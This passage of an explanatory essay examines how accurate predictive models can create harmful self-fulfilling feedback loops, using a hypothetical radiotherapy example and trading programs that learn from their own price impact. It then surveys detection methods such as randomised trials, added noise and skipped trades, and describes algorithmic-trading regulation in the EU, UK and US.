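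In medicine, a decision based on a prediction can change whether the patient survives. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. The treatment has unpleasant side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients likely to live long enough to benefit. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate.

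The paper gives no figures for this example, so suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. The model learns these rates correctly, and the hospital stops giving the fast group radiotherapy. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours. Without it, 60 of the slow group would still survive six months, compared with only 20 of the fast group.

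| | Everyone treated | Only slow group treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow group: survivors out of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast group: survivors out of 100 | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The last row shows a standard measure of how well a model separates patients who survive from those who don't. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A useless model scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For a model that sorts patients into two groups, it is simply:

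> AUC = ½ · (share of survivors in the slow group + share of deaths in the fast group)

Under the new policy, 60 of the 80 survivors are in the slow group and 80 of the 120 deaths are in the fast group, so the AUC is ½ · (0.75 + 0.67), or 0.71. The model seems to have improved because 20 more people died, all of them in the group with the worse predicted outcome.

Testing the model's *calibration* instead, by comparing its predicted rates with the actual ones, would catch the problem at first. The model predicted 40% survival for the fast group, but only 20% survived, so it is no longer calibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either treatment didn't change, or it changed only for patients whose outcomes don't depend on it.

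Retraining would remove this warning. If the hospital noticed the poor calibration and refitted the model on recent patients, the new model would predict 20% survival for the fast group. The hospital would continue to withhold treatment, and 20% would continue to survive. The model would then be performatively stable and well calibrated, with a better AUC than the original. Because no recent patient with a fast-growing tumour would have received radiotherapy, the hospital could not detect the mistake from recent records. The simulated traders that abandoned a profitable strategy after one unlucky loss were stuck for the same reason.

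A helpful model can look as if it has failed. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks. A hospital uses a model to find the high-risk group and gives them a drug that halves their risk, which prevents 20 heart attacks. Both groups now have 20 heart attacks, so the model's AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.5. Someone who monitored only accuracy would withdraw the model.

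A change in AUC can therefore mean that patients are doing better or worse, depending on what doctors did before and what the model predicts. If the hospital in the radiotherapy example had previously treated nobody, and then began treating the patients with the best outlook, a higher AUC would mean that more of those patients were surviving. Van Amsterdam and colleagues set out all the combinations in a table. It applies only if doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into just two groups, conditions that real hospitals rarely meet.

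The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, and the study it relies on for the response of fast-growing tumours dates from 1966, but the calculations don't depend on extreme numbers. In the paper's numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 even when the treatment helped patients on average. Similar decisions occur in practice. Doctors use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, and Fybish and Susnjak discuss models of mortality risk that can influence decisions to withdraw life support. Withholding treatment may well be right in many of these cases, but an accurate prediction can't establish that it is.

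The paper's preferred correction is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers would give randomly chosen doctors access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. In the radiotherapy example, doctors without the model would continue to treat the fast group, and 40% of those patients would survive instead of 20%. Such trials are slow and expensive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance, which would improve in this example.

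### Who pays for the mistake, and who would notice?

| Setting | Who bears the cost | Who would profit from correcting it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | The firm and its investors | A competitor who can afford to wait | Selling the position |
| Airline seats | The airline | The airline | A flight with no cheap fares |
| Shop prices | Customers | A shop that cuts its price alone | A price change unrelated to the rival's |
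| Policing | Residents | Nobody directly | Patrols at random |
| Medicine | Patients | Nobody directly | A randomised trial |

A trading firm has two safeguards that don't depend on anyone deciding to investigate, though neither is reliable. The firm has to sell eventually, and competitors can profit from trading against its mistake.

A single accidental discount could also expose the shops' error. When both charge 50, each shop's software calculates that cutting its price to 45 would lower its daily earnings from 2,500 to 2,475. If the rival stayed at 50, the cut would actually raise them to 2,700. But the shops are earning more than they would under normal competition, so they have little reason to look for a mistake in their software, and their customers can't see it.

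An airline has a strong motive to find the error because it loses its own money, but its sales reports will make it look as if customers no longer want expensive tickets. A competitor has no reason to correct this impression.

The people harmed by a policing or medical model usually can't correct it, and nobody can make money by betting against it. Time doesn't necessarily expose the error either. The hospital knows within six months which patients have died, much sooner than some funds discover that a strategy doesn't work, but each death in the fast group makes the decision not to treat those patients look more justified.

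## How can an operator detect the loop and stop it?

A hospital needs a randomised trial to find out whether its prediction model is harming patients, and a trading firm is in much the same position. Old price records can't tell it what its program's orders do to prices. Schmitt's model of this problem has one line:

> next return = what history predicts + β · action + noise

Passive data fit every value of β equally well, so to complete the proof Schmitt only has to show that β matters once the program trades. In the web-search example, the program forecasts 20 basis points when the signal is +1, and the true effect is zero. Let β be the number of basis points by which the program's order moves the recorded return. Leaving out the noise, the average squared error in live use is:

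> (20 − β)²

On passive data the error is 400 whatever β is. In live use it is 100 if β is 10, and zero if β is 20, because the program then produces exactly the return it forecast. If the impact fades during the scored day and the record shows a fall of 10, the error is 900. The operator cannot work out from passive data, however much there is, which of these live errors to expect.

Live records can't show whether the signal predicts prices or the program's own orders move them either, because the orders follow the signal exactly. Retraining changes how much the program trades on a given signal, which is why Hardt's calculation can work from two retrainings. But each retraining provides only one such change.

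An operator can sometimes use simple arithmetic to rule out its own trades as the sole cause of a pattern. A fund that buys 0.01% of a day's volume in a share with 1% daily volatility moves the price by about 1 basis point at most, so it can't have caused a 10-basis-point pattern by itself. Schmitt also suggests rerunning historical tests with several assumed levels of price impact and of adoption by other firms. If the same model performs best in every test, the operator may not need an experiment to choose between models. The reruns take only computer time, but their result is reliable only if the assumed levels cover the real ones.

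### Adding noise on purpose

Schmitt shows that ordinary regression can recover β if some of the program's actions are random. Random orders are unrelated to the signal, the news or anyone else's plans, so if prices are higher on average after random purchases than after random sales, the orders must have caused the difference.

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2014), had already proposed a gentle version of this for a search engine. Their example is a program that predicts whether a search result is news, partly from how many people click on it. The search engine features the results that look like news, more people click on them, and they look even more like news. In a large company many such programs feed into one another, so nobody may know every route by which a prediction can affect later ones, and switching a program off may break something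 else. The researchers therefore add a small random amount to each prediction and check whether the next prediction rises when the random amount was positive. For *n* predictions:

> standard error of the estimated feedback = natural noise / (added noise · √n)

The operator can reduce the natural noise by first removing whatever today's prediction already reveals about tomorrow's.

Their pilot study used about 100,000 records from search-engine logs. They wrote half a dozen artificial feedback rules into these records, added noise over five simulated periods, and recovered the approximate shape of the feedback. This was a fair test of the method, since the artificial rules broke one of its assumptions. But the researchers had added the feedback themselves, so the pilot didn't measure any feedback in the live system.

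A trading firm would have to change one thing. Wager and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed, whereas the web-search loop runs through retraining, because buying a share today doesn't change how many people search for the company tomorrow. The firm should therefore check whether the random part of each forecast predicts the next *return*, not the next forecast. (If the signal is itself a past price change, the original version may work too.)

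Adding more noise greatly reduces the number of daily returns the program needs to detect the loop. Suppose *g* is 0.5, impact is proportional to order size, and daily returns have a standard deviation of 100 basis points. If the random amounts have a standard deviation of 5 basis points, a quarter of the original forecast, the program needs 6,400 daily returns for a *g* of 0.5 to be two standard errors from zero. If they have a standard deviation of 20 basis points, it needs 400.

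A program that trades 500 different shares could collect 6,400 returns in 13 days. Shares tend to move together, which made Hardt's two-retraining calculation slower than it first appeared. Their moving together does little harm here as long as the program draws a separate random number for each share, because a rise in the whole market will then lift the shares with positive noise about as much as those with negative noise.

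### What 1,600 random orders cost

The simplest experiment is to place whole orders at random, with a coin flip deciding between buying and selling. Suppose each order moves the price by 10 basis points, while ordinary price movements over the measurement period have a standard deviation of 200. That is typical of four days' movement in a share with 1% daily volatility. For each order, the operator takes the return that followed and reverses its sign if the order was a sale. The average of these figures estimates the impact, and its standard error after *n* orders is:

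> 200 / √n

For 10 basis points to equal two standard errors, the standard error has to be 5, so *n* must be (200/5)², or 1,600.

Even 1,600 orders is rather optimistic, because with exactly that many the estimate will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the impact takes about 3,100. Schmitt's theorem provides a guarantee that allows for less favourable conditions, and it requires even more orders. If the signal and the order are each +1 or −1 and unrelated to each other, his formula requires about 14,000 orders to be 95% sure of an error below 10 basis points. *Optimizing Broker Performance Evaluation* (2024) also puts the number of orders needed for simple estimates of trading costs in the thousands.

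Measuring over one day instead of four would halve the noise and cut the number of orders needed from 1,600 to 400, if the impact in that day's return were still 10 basis points. But the operator would learn nothing about how much of the impact lasts.

Random orders also lose money. If half the impact remains when the program starts to sell, each completed trade loses about 8.3 basis points by the formula given earlier. With orders of $500,000, the whole experiment loses about $670,000 before fees. Smaller orders would reduce this loss, as long as the square-root law still applies to them. An order a quarter of the size has half the impact, so the operator needs four times as many orders to detect it. The total amount traded stays the same, but the loss on each dollar halves.

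Firms can avoid unnecessary trades by randomising some feature of the orders they already have to place. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (2017) analyses an experiment at AHL Partners, a firm that trades mainly financial futures by computer. During 2016 the firm randomly assigned orders to either a human trader or an algorithm. This can show which executes orders better, but it can't show what the price would have done without the order, because the order is executed either way. Randomly changing the size of planned orders would come closer to showing that.

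*Adaptive Execution* (2012) argues for some deliberate experimenting. In its model, a program that learns its price impact while trading can do significantly better if it trades more than its immediate goals require. Without a penalty on large estimates, the program is likely to overestimate its impact, which may lead it to experiment less. It then collects less of the data that would correct the overestimate, like the simulated traders who gave up a good strategy after one unlucky loss.

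### Separating impact from foresight

Most firms have far more ordinary trades than random ones, but ordinary trades make market impact look larger than it is. A fund buys when it expects a rise. If its forecasts are any good, the price would have risen somewhat anyway, and a regression of returns on orders will include that rise in its estimate of impact. More ordinary trades will make the fund more confident in this estimate without correcting it. *Exploiting causal biases in market impact models* describes the usual consequence, which is that the fund thinks trading is more expensive than it is and places orders that are too small.

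In *Getting More for Less*, Webster and Westray (2025) fit a model to the large, biased record with a penalty that shrinks its estimates, then use a small set of random trades to choose the strength of the penalty. Choosing the penalty takes fewer random trades than fitting the whole model. In their simulation, 250 random trades used this way gave better results than 1,250 in a standard experiment, according to *Buy-side quants of the year*. The same proportional saving would cut 1,600 orders to about 320. It is far from certain that the saving would carry over to real markets, because the result came from a simulator that Westray had written, and *Exploiting causal biases in market impact models* describes the method as untested in live trading. Capital Fund Management, by contrast, has run a conventional experiment with random trades, which took a year.

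This bias disappears for a phantom correlation because the signal contains no information about the price. The whole average return that follows the program's orders is impact, and the ordinary regression measures it correctly. But the operator doesn't know that the correlation is a phantom. Inside one firm, the people who build forecasts can count the 10 basis points as proof that their signal works, while the people who execute the orders count the same 10 as a cost of trading.

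The firm can run a quick check by adding the return its forecasters claim to the price impact its traders claim, for the same trades and interval, and comparing the total with the recorded return. If the total is 20 basis points and the recorded return is 10, the two groups are counting some of the same price movement.

### Subtracting the impact before retraining

Once a firm has an estimate of its impact, it can remove that amount from every price it trains on:

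> corrected return = recorded return − estimated impact

If the estimate is *e* times the true impact, the feedback that remains is:

> remaining g = g · (1 − e)

*Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models* (Thumm and Chen, 2026) shows how wrong such estimates can be, using a simulated market in which hidden information affects both the orders and the price. An ordinary regression overstated the impact by 68% when this information had its strongest effect on the price. When the information had no direct effect on the price, the regression understated the impact by 43%, because it compared the response to a sustained order with the response to constantly changing ones.

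The table applies both errors to the web-search example, with *g* held at 0.5.

| Impact estimate | Remaining *g* | False pattern of 20 after three retrainings | A true effect of 5 settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing subtracted | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 43% too low | 0.22 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 68% too high | −0.34 | −0.8 | 3.7 |

A poor estimate is therefore much better than none. At a *g* of 1.05, the false pattern would otherwise grow, but it will shrink if the estimate is anywhere between about 5% and 195% of the true impact. Correcting the size of a real pattern requires a more accurate estimate.

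The impact estimate has to come from something other than the trades under suspicion. If the operator regresses returns on the program's usual orders, the estimate will include any true effect of the signal, and subtracting it will make every pattern look false. Thumm and Chen prefer a neural network trained on thousands of simulated markets in which the true impact is known. When hidden information strongly affected prices, this network was more accurate than the standard methods they tried. But they acknowledge that ordinary trading data can't determine the impact when the information is hidden, so the network's estimates depend on the simulated markets used to train it. In one comparison, training it four times longer left its error almost unchanged, while a different mix of simulated markets cut the error by 57%. They also applied it to thousands of bursts of trading in cryptocurrencies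 and Nasdaq shares, but those results can't show that it works because nobody knows what would have happened without the trades.

Subtraction also misses the impact of other firms. Suppose several firms trade on the same false pattern, each firm's orders move the price by 0.6 times its own forecast, and each firm removes its own impact perfectly. With two firms, each learns from the other's trades, but the error shrinks by 40% at every retraining. With three, each learns from the other two firms' trades, and the error eventually grows by 20% at every retraining.

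Finally, the firm has to subtract the impact of a trade from later days' returns as well as from the return on the day of the trade. A purchase that raises today's price will lower later returns as its impact fades, so the firm needs a full record of its recent orders and a reasonable model of how their impact decays.

### Waiting for the sale

A firm can avoid some of these estimates by judging its program on completed trades. As the example of the $100 share showed, a purchase can look profitable at the current price and still lose money on sale. If the impact is 10 basis points and half of it remains at the sale, a trade on a false pattern shows, on average, a mark-to-market profit of 3.3 basis points when the order finishes and a loss of 8.3 basis points after the sale.

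This gets the sign right, but slowly. If the noise in each completed trade is 200 basis points, it takes about 2,300 trades before an average loss of 8.3 basis points equals two standard errors. A fund that holds each position for three months gets only four results a year per position. It could instead use the impact-adjusted valuation proposed by Caccioli and colleagues, which values an open position at roughly what a sale would fetch. That gives a result every day, but again requires an impact estimate.

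Profits from completed trades are also unreliable when other traders keep buying. In the example, their buying needs to raise the price by only 8.3 basis points between the system's purchase and sale to hide the loss.

A real pattern may fail this test too. If web searches really predicted a rise of 5 basis points, the trade would still lose about 3 basis points on average. The firm should stop making that trade at its current size, but it should not conclude that the pattern was false.

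### Charging for the common trade

The penalty in Hardt's equations shrinks true patterns as well as false ones. Without feedback, a penalty of 0.2 reduces a true effect of 5 basis points to 4.2. A more selective penalty would mainly restrain the positions that many firms share.

According to Benhamou and colleagues, firms hold too much of these positions because a fund that buys pays for only some of the price impact and imposes the rest on others making the same trade. In their numerical example, ten identical funds each choose a position of 0.476 units, although they would do best as a group if each held 0.333. A charge proportional to each fund's own position multiplied by everyone else's would bring them down to 0.333. The charge would be zero on a trade that no other fund was making.

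They then let the funds respond to past returns. Let λ be the amount by which one unit of position lowers the next return, *N* the number of funds, *q* the increase in each fund's desired position after a return of 1%, and *c* the strength of a penalty on the funds' total position. With all of these positive, the market is stable if:

> λ · N · q / (1 + c · N) < 1

Suppose λ is 0.02%, *N* is 10 and *q* is 6. Without a penalty, the left-hand side is 1.2, so an unexpected return of +1% leads to −1.2%, then +1.44%, and the swings keep growing. A penalty of 0.1 doubles the denominator, so the same return leads to −0.6%, then +0.36%, and the swings die away. Any penalty above 0.02 would make the loop stable in this example.

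This loop is self-defeating, but the penalty shrinks positions, which weakens feedback of either sign. With proportional impact, the same penalty would also cut a self-confirming *g* from 1.2 to 0.6.

A single fund can't calculate the ideal charge because it doesn't know what others hold. Benhamou and colleagues use a substitute based on public prices. They find the main common movement in a group of assets over the past 104 weeks and penalize the assets that take part in it most. They tested this on ten exchange-traded funds covering shares, property, bonds, gold and commodities, over 760 weeks from January 2012 to July 2026. The basic strategy held the three funds with the best returns over the past year. Trading costs were 10 basis points of the value traded.

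| | Basic strategy | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| Volatility | 12.6% | 10.7% |
| Excess return relative to risk (Sharpe ratio) | 0.664 | 0.667 |
| Maximum drawdown | 23.6% | 14.1% |

Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a previous peak. The improvement of about 9.5 percentage points could easily be luck, because its 95% interval runs from 3.3 points worse to 18.4 points better. A maximum drawdown depends on the worst episode in the record, and 760 weeks contain few crises. Part of the improvement also comes from taking less risk. Reducing the basic strategy's positions to match the other strategy's volatility brought its maximum drawdown to 19.9%.

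The choice of penalty strength is another reason for caution. The researchers tried seven values, including zero, and during development chose 0.75, which gave the smallest drawdown. The values on either side, 0.5 and 1, gave drawdowns of 16.4% and 16.8%. The researchers report results for all seven values, and they also repeated the test with each of the ten funds left out in turn. The penalty reduced the drawdown in nine of these tests but increased it slightly when they left out gold. The median reduction across all ten was 5.4 points.

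More importantly, the test replays historical prices, which the strategy's orders can't move. So it can show what would have happened to a small investor who avoided the common movement, but not whether the penalty weakens the feedback. Benhamou and colleagues say that linking the common movement to crowding by AI systems would require records of what funds held and traded.

### How small is small enough?

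Schmitt's bound on the gap between passive and live error suggests trading less, but this is expensive under the square-root law because halving the impact means cutting the order to a quarter. Suppose a real pattern predicts a move of 20 basis points and an order for 1% of the day's volume costs 10 in impact. Cutting the order to 0.25% lowers that cost to 5, but total profit falls by more than 60%.

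A firm that sizes its orders for maximum profit will therefore accept a lot of impact. If *k* sets the scale of the impact, the profit from an order of size *Q* on a forecast of *F* is roughly:

> Q · (F − k · √Q)

This is greatest when the impact, k · √Q, equals two-thirds of *F*. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023) gives the same fraction for large orders on a lasting forecast, and one half if impact is proportional to order size. For a false pattern, sensible order sizes therefore produce a *g* of about 0.67, provided the scored return includes the full impact.

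That is below 1, but not by much. If the true impact is 1.5 times what the firm believes, *g* reaches 1. Three firms that size their orders this way on the same signal, each ignoring the others, would raise *g* to about 1.15 if the market responds to their combined purchases as it would to one large order. Funds often mistake foresight for impact. This error costs them some profit, but it also makes their orders smaller, which gives some accidental protection against the loop.

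Sizing orders this way prevents the false pattern from getting stuck at 5 basis points, as it did in the web-search example. The profit-maximising order is proportional to the square of the forecast, so halving the forecast cuts the order to a quarter of its size and halves its impact, and *g* stays at 0.67. A false pattern of 20 basis points would then fall below 1 basis point after eight retrainings.

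A fixed cap gives a simpler guarantee. If a program never trades more than 0.1% of daily volume in a share with 1% daily volatility, its orders move the price by about 3 basis points at most. Its own trading can't sustain a false pattern much larger than that. If trading costs are higher than the pattern, a program that ignores forecasts below its costs will stop trading on it. The cap should be based on average volume over the past few weeks, not on the latest minute's volume, which the selling program of May 2010 used. A cap on one firm's trading doesn't limit the combined effect of several firms.

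### Letting some signals pass

The most direct protection is for the program to skip a randomly chosen tenth of the trades its signal calls for, and for the operator to retrain the model only on data from those occasions. The program's new orders then stay out of its training data. The operator can also estimate how much the program's trades move prices by comparing returns after the skipped trades with returns after the trades it made.

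If the pattern is real, skipping a tenth of the trades costs the firm about a tenth of its profit. If the pattern is false, skipping trades saves money. Unlike random orders, this experiment therefore costs least when the pattern is false, which is when the firm most needs it. But it is slow, because detecting an impact of 10 basis points at two standard errors, with 200 basis points of noise per signal, takes about 17,800 signals if the firm skips a tenth of them, or 6,400 if it skips half.

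Skipping isolated days may not be enough, because a trade's impact on the price may take about ten days to fade. If the program bought yesterday and does nothing today, today's return will still include some of yesterday's impact. A firm that trades hundreds of stocks could choose some at random, stop trading them for a month, and ignore the first two weeks of data. A computer should choose the stocks, because people would tend to skip the trades they already doubted.

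The shares a firm leaves untouched are passive data only with respect to its own trades. If a competitor trades them on the same signal, the false pattern will appear in them too. Firms could agree to leave the same shares alone, but they would have to tell one another what they were testing, which few would do.

### What supervisors require

Financial supervisors have detailed expectations for trading algorithms, mostly designed to prevent accidents like Knight Capital's. The EU's main technical rules, RTS 6 under the securities law MiFID II, require firms to test algorithms before using them, limit the orders they can send, monitor them while they run and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Firms must also assess and validate their own systems regularly.

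The EU's markets authority, ESMA (2026), published a briefing in February to help national supervisors apply these rules more consistently. It covers order limits, governance, testing and outsourcing, and briefly discusses artificial intelligence. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* identifies two existing provisions that apply to AI. Supervisors should check how firms consider AI in their self-assessments, and firms should be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the briefing isn't binding, but advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

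It may still apply to many firms that don't think of themselves as algorithmic traders. According to DAS INVESTMENT's *Algo-Trading*, ESMA counts automated portfolio rebalancing as algorithmic trading if a computer sets the timing, price or size of an order, even when a person approves it. Cyprus Mail's *EU financial regulator targets AI and tokenisation in new supervision drive* (2026) reports that ESMA has since made firms' use of AI one of the first subjects of a new supervisory priority.

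In the UK, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has had its own expectations in force since June 2018. Its *Algorithmic trading* (2018) emphasises governance and risk controls, and applies them even to otherwise unregulated markets, such as spot currency trades. The Bank and the PRA have also made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026). CMS's *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's other main financial regulator, found wide differences in how well a sample of trading firms complied with RTS 6.

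In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2010 market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The commission fined Knight $12 million under this rule in 2013.

Under the requirements described here, firms don't have to check whether a model is learning from its own price impact. Order limits may help by accident, as a volume cap may, but a program caught in the loop can send orders of normal size at normal prices. Tests on historical prices can't reveal the problem either.

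A switch that cancels every order will stop the trading, but the prices the program has already moved stay in its data. If the firm retrains the program on those prices before restarting it, the program may learn the same false correlation again. The days after a shutdown provide some data without the program's orders, but firms tend to use the switch during a malfunction or a crisis, when prices aren't behaving normally.

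The EU's self-assessment would be a natural place to add a check. A supervisor could ask a firm for the average return after signals that its program skipped at random.
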